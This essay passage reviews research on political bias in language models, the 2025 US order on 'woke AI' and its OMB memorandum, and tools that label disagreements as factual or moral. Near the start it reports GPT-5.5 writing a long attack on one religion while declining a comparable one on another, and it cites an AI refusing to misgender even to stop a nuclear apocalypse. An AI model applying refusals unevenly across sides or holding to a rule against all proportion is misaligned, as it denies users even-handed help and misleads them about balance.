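The models didn't get that much worse in six months. Anthropic mostly measured whether a model helps both sides, and had warned that stricter definitions would give lower scores. In one of the new examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a narrower critique with many qualifications instead. The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides alike, which raised its score for tone and framing from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent.

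Their second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", doesn't quite measure consistency. The grader scores each answer separately and the researchers average the scores, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get the same 50 per cent as one that half-helped both.

All tests based on pairs also assume that the two sides deserve the same treatment. That is reasonable for tone but less so for evidence, which Anthropic's graders also compared. If one health plan would cover more people, an honest case for the other has to rest on something else, such as cost or choice, and may have weaker evidence behind it. In that case, a model that presented both plans as equally well supported would look more balanced but be less accurate.

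### Slanted summaries of balanced news

Summaries are a more direct test of an assistant that works from vetted documents. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave open models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles and classified the content of their summaries by political leaning. A balanced summary would contain about a third of each, but centrist content made up only 4 to 22 per cent. The smaller Qwen2.5 models produced 44 to 54 per cent left-leaning content, and the Llama 3 models 50 to 56 per cent right-leaning content. So organisers could vet every document and still give participants a slanted summary.

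*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The better summaries were closer to the left-leaning coverage. This may reflect a slant in the models, but it would also happen if the centrist reports were themselves closer to the left-leaning coverage.

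Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that models are often slanted, but the direction researchers find depends on the model and on what they count.

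### What the US order classes as ideology

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

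The order gives three examples of what has gone wrong, and lists several concepts that it counts as part of DEI.

| Example or concept in the order | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Changing the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures | Factual: historians know who they were |
| Refusing to celebrate white people's achievements, but celebrating those of other races | Value judgment about equal treatment |
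| Telling a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse | Value judgment |
| "Unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" | Mixed: researchers can measure unequal treatment, but the terms depend on definitions |

Only the pictures are plainly inaccurate. The refusal is unfair, and hardly anyone would defend the advice about the apocalypse, but neither is a false statement of fact. The order presents all three as failures of truthfulness or accuracy.

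The concepts matter more in practice. Economists can send employers identical job applications under different names and count the replies. People who accept the same figures may still disagree about whether a gap amounts to systemic racism, because that depends on what the term means. The order takes one side of that argument by listing the term as ideology. It also defines DEI to include the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", so under the order's definition DEI conflicts with truth before anyone checks a particular claim.

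An agency that asks a model to summarise research on hiring could therefore get conflicting guidance from the order. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report the findings, while the order's introduction treats some terms that researchers use as a threat to reliable AI. The rules are milder than the introduction. They forbid developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can also comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results.

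Supporters describe the order as a defence of accuracy. At the signing, Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that contracts would hold models to "a standard of truthfulness" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). They have a point about the pictures, which misrepresented history because a developer wanted diversity.

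Opponents reject the idea that DEI is a dogma. In the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the chair of a congressional caucus on diversity calls DEI's principles part of the Constitution's unfinished promises. This defends DEI as a set of values but does not address whether a particular model got its facts wrong, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

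The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed rules in December 2025 in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its version of the neutrality principle drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for their usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for bias test results, and OMB suggests testing with pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. Fortune (2025) had linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

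The memorandum doesn't list approved facts or set up a body to rule on disputed ones. Agencies have to judge whether a model complies, largely from information the seller gives them. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, has to pay for removing the system. That gives companies a reason to avoid any answer an official might call ideological, including some that are true.

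Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The published tests show how much self-evaluation can matter, because a company that wanted to look neutral could report how often its model helps both sides and leave out how the model describes each side.

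## Software that labels disagreements as factual or moral

The US order on AI leaves officials and companies to decide whether an answer is factual or ideological. Some researchers use language models to make a similar decision, classifying a disagreement between two people as one about facts or values based on what they have said. A mediator could use this label, because evidence may settle a factual dispute, while a clash of values may call for a compromise.

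In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried using software to label experts' disagreements about the risks of AI as factual or moral. The first version of the paper covers 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast up to April 2025 and analyses 1,130 conclusions about AI. A longer version from September 2026 analyses 1,943. More than 60 per cent of the guests who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, so the results describe prominent experts rather than the public.

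### From an interview to a root disagreement

In the first version, GPT-4.1 divided each transcript by topic. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what the guest said about AI. GPT-4.1 checked both summaries against the transcript and combined them. The same three models then broke each argument into premises and a conclusion. They also added premises the speaker had left unstated, on the assumption that the argument was meant to be coherent.

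The models gave each premise one of five labels: current fact (something is or was the case), forecast (something will happen), cause (one thing leads to another), definition (what a term covers), or value (something is good or bad). They then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and looked for the root disagreement, which is the earliest conflict that doesn't depend on another. The later version allows several root disagreements per pair.

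Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect machines to displace workers, but the software found that they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the job market will recover by itself. It also found that they disagree about values, including whether a change that helps people on average but harms many is an emergency.

On the risk of human extinction, the first version had 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments. Pairing each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a disagreement.

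| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 38.1% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| Cause | 28.0% | 36.9% |
| Definition | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Value | 15.1% | 1.2% |

The published shares in the last column add up to slightly more than 100. Opponents often argued from current facts but disagreed over them only half as often as that would predict. In the 39 disagreeing pairs about jobs, the root disagreement was about causes 59 per cent of the time and never about values. Most of those disputes were about whether earlier technologies are a guide to AI. The 2026 version added a debate on AI companions and social relationships. In that debate, definitions and values were the root more often than their share of the premises would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

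These figures are less certain than they look. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 arguments, so one unusual optimist can affect 43 pairs. The guests were also not answering each other; Altman's interview, for example, came more than 300 episodes after Dalio's.

The near absence of value disagreements is the weakest result. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. One such premise was that the destruction of humanity is bad, which no guest would dispute. People do disagree about whether new medicines are worth a small risk of extinction, but a model that is only filling gaps in an argument is unlikely to add that question.

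### One argument under two codebooks

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a different codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) for posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. This codebook labels the main claim of each post as fact, value or policy, and counts causal and predictive claims as fact. Its definitions also fit single premises.

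The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent AI. These are five of his premises, including one that the models supplied.

| Premise | Truong and colleagues | Codebook of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling superintelligence is impossible | Current fact | Fact |
| Superintelligent systems will be unpredictable | Forecast | Fact |
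| A single failure could be fatal for humanity | Cause | Fact |
| "Ikigai risk" means that people lose meaning and purpose | Definition | No obvious place |
| Unavoidable catastrophic risks are unacceptable (supplied) | Value | Value |

The choice of codebook can determine whether most disagreements count as factual. Under one codebook, fewer than a fifth of the root disagreements about extinction concern facts. Under another, which counts current facts, forecasts and causes as fact, 82 per cent do. If annotators count disputes over definitions as value disagreements, the share of value disagreements rises from 1 to 18 per cent.

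Both codebooks are reasonable. The second is closer to the ordinary meaning of "factual claim", while the first is more useful to a mediator, who can look up a current fact but not a forecast.

Even with five labels, some premises could fit more than one. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the extinction scenarios are implausible, said that people can control AI's behaviour through design, whereas Yampolskiy claimed that control is impossible. The software labelled this a disagreement about current facts, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so it could equally be labelled a disagreement about a forecast. The wider dispute is over whether AI is designed or has properties that its designers can't anticipate, and Truong and colleagues themselves describe it as mainly causal.

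### How often people and models agree

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Two members of Chen and colleagues' team labelled 100 posts as fact, value or policy and reached a kappa of 0.45. In the whole collection, GPT-5.1 labelled 45 per cent of posts as value, 28 per cent as fact and 27 per cent as policy. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 35 posts in 100, so a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to agreement on about 64.

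GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.45 with one of the two people and 0.68 with the other. With another model, GLM-5.2, it was 0.75, and the two models agreed on about 84 posts in 100. The models may agree more because training on similar text led them to label posts in similar ways, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their labels are better.

People can label statements more consistently with other categories. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) reports that Park and Cardie reached an agreement score of 0.73 in 2014 when they sorted propositions into four types. *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (2023) describes a later collection of public comments on proposed regulations, labeled with five types that separate facts from "testimony", meaning what people report from their own experience. Without that category, people labeling a tenant's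 account of a damp flat would have to put it under another type.

Identifying exactly where two people disagree is harder than identifying whether they disagree. In *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025), annotators judged whether opposed arguments agreed or conflicted, and inter-annotator agreement was 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. When they judged the same thing for single concepts within the arguments, it was 0.03, hardly better than chance.

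The models in the podcast study had a milder version of this problem. Depending on the debate, both worker models found 69 to 74 per cent of the conflicts, but they tied them to exactly the same premises only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. When they matched on a conflict, they gave it the same label 83 to 87 per cent of the time.

Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can summarise an argument, but the reviewers did not check the labels or the conflicts.

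At least one published conflict looks mistaken. The economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, said that software could replace routine office work but that few people would lose their jobs in the next five years. The software recorded a factual disagreement about whether machines were already displacing workers on a large scale, but the two men agreed in the premises it extracted that machines were not. A mediator who trusted the label would have looked for statistics on a point that neither man disputed.

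### CONSIDER

CONSIDER is a prototype chatbot from the University of Oxford for people with strong views on subjects such as abortion, immigration or war. It uses several language models to help users understand their own values by arguing with an opponent. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot's five stages.

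The user first picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. The chatbot then asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct or confirm. In the third stage, another model creates an opponent with its own values, commitments and claims. It does this before the argument starts, so that the opponent won't drift towards the user's way of putting things.

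In the fourth stage, a model argues from the opponent's position. It also tries to identify whether the two sides disagree about cause and effect or about which moral commitment comes first. Finally, other models list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and show how much considerations such as harm and fairness featured in the conversation.

The Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that a group can endorse, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject agreement as a goal here. They think coherent moral outlooks can support opposite positions on such issues, so there may be no principled middle ground. They also doubt that moving towards the middle shows better thinking. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the machine.

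Their alternative comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true, or may contain part of the truth, and that even a false one helps people understand why they believe what they do. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

This is convincing for conflicts of value, but less so when a position rests on a false belief, because then it would be good for both sides to accept the truth. CONSIDER can do little to help with that because it can't search for evidence, and its designers acknowledge that it may fail to challenge misinformation. They told the model to be curious about a user's evidence and to probe it conditionally, without necessarily disputing it.

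Suppose a user says she wants less immigration because immigrants commit most of the crime in her city. The chatbot could ask whether she would still want less immigration if police figures showed otherwise. If so, she has another reason, which they can discuss. If not, her view depends on what the figures show, which CONSIDER can't look up.

The model that diagnoses the disagreement also has to argue one side of it, so a user may not trust its diagnosis that the dispute is really about values. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also list disputes about evidence and expertise among the signs of a radical moral disagreement, so the two sides may not agree on which of their claims evidence could settle. And a user who rightly refuses to doubt a well-established fact could get a low rating for humility.

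Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. One is that arguing with a machine may harden people's views. When the paper appeared in May, nobody had tested whether the tool helps its users.

### What a wrong label can do

Labels seem to affect what people think is worth trying. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) asked Americans to read about two managers who disagreed over a workplace nursery or a technology for cutting emissions. In their last experiment, 475 participants rated agreement about 0.3 points less likely on a five-point scale when the managers differed about moral duties than when they differed about consequences. Two earlier experiments had not shown this clearly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

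In one of the earlier experiments, participants suggested remedies for disagreements between managers, and they mentioned research or statistics only when the managers disagreed purely about consequences. If people react to software in the same way, labeling a dispute "about values" could leave a false belief uncorrected, because nobody would look for evidence.

In the debate on AI companions, for example, the software labelled all the disagreements between Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman as evaluative. Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, argued that such chatbots can make people less lonely and said that 80 per cent of conversations make users feel better immediately. Huberman, a neuroscientist, was worried about AI personas on dating apps because he prefers real human contact. Whether users are less lonely a year later is a factual question that Kuyda's figure doesn't answer,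 and the label gives readers no reason to ask it.

The opposite mistake is to label a partly moral dispute as factual, which implies that one side is merely ignorant. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI designed to capture human intimacy as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction, while Mark Zuckerberg imagined AIs joining meetings as realistic team members. The software called this a factual disagreement. Researchers can study how chatbots affect friendships, but no measurement will show that a chatbot is a weapon of mass destruction, because calling it that is also a moral judgment.

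A single label may also fit some people on one side of a disagreement but not others. During the pandemic, one opponent of compulsory masks might have doubted that masks worked, while another accepted that they did but thought personal freedom mattered more. Evidence that masks work could help with the first objection but not the second.

Koçak, Puranam and Yegin suggest that when the source of a conflict is unclear, mediators might present it as mainly about causes, so that people at least try to resolve it. They rightly call this idea "possibly more controversial", since someone whose objection is moral may reasonably feel that the mediator hasn't listened.

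Defenders of these tools can reply that people already label disagreements, usually without saying so. An editor labels a claim by moving it from a briefing's background section to its arguments, and a moderator labels a question by referring it to the experts. They can add that a label is better when everyone can see and dispute it. The mistakes described above are visible only because Truong and colleagues published the premises beside the labels. The Oxford team has also published CONSIDER's instructions and code.

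The reply is good if the people concerned can change the label. In the podcast study, guests could not correct the premises attributed to them. In CONSIDER's design, users confirm the summary of their own view but not the diagnosis of the disagreement.

*TruthSplit* (2026) describes a tool that traces each side's reasoning from values to conclusion and shows where the two diverge. This trace is easier to check than a single label. But one of the tool's categories, "assumption gaps", covers both empirical and normative assumptions, so users can't tell from the category alone whether evidence would help resolve a disagreement.

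A simple improvement would be to ask both people to label their disagreement before the software does. If one calls it factual and the other calls it moral, a mediator should know that before looking up any figures.
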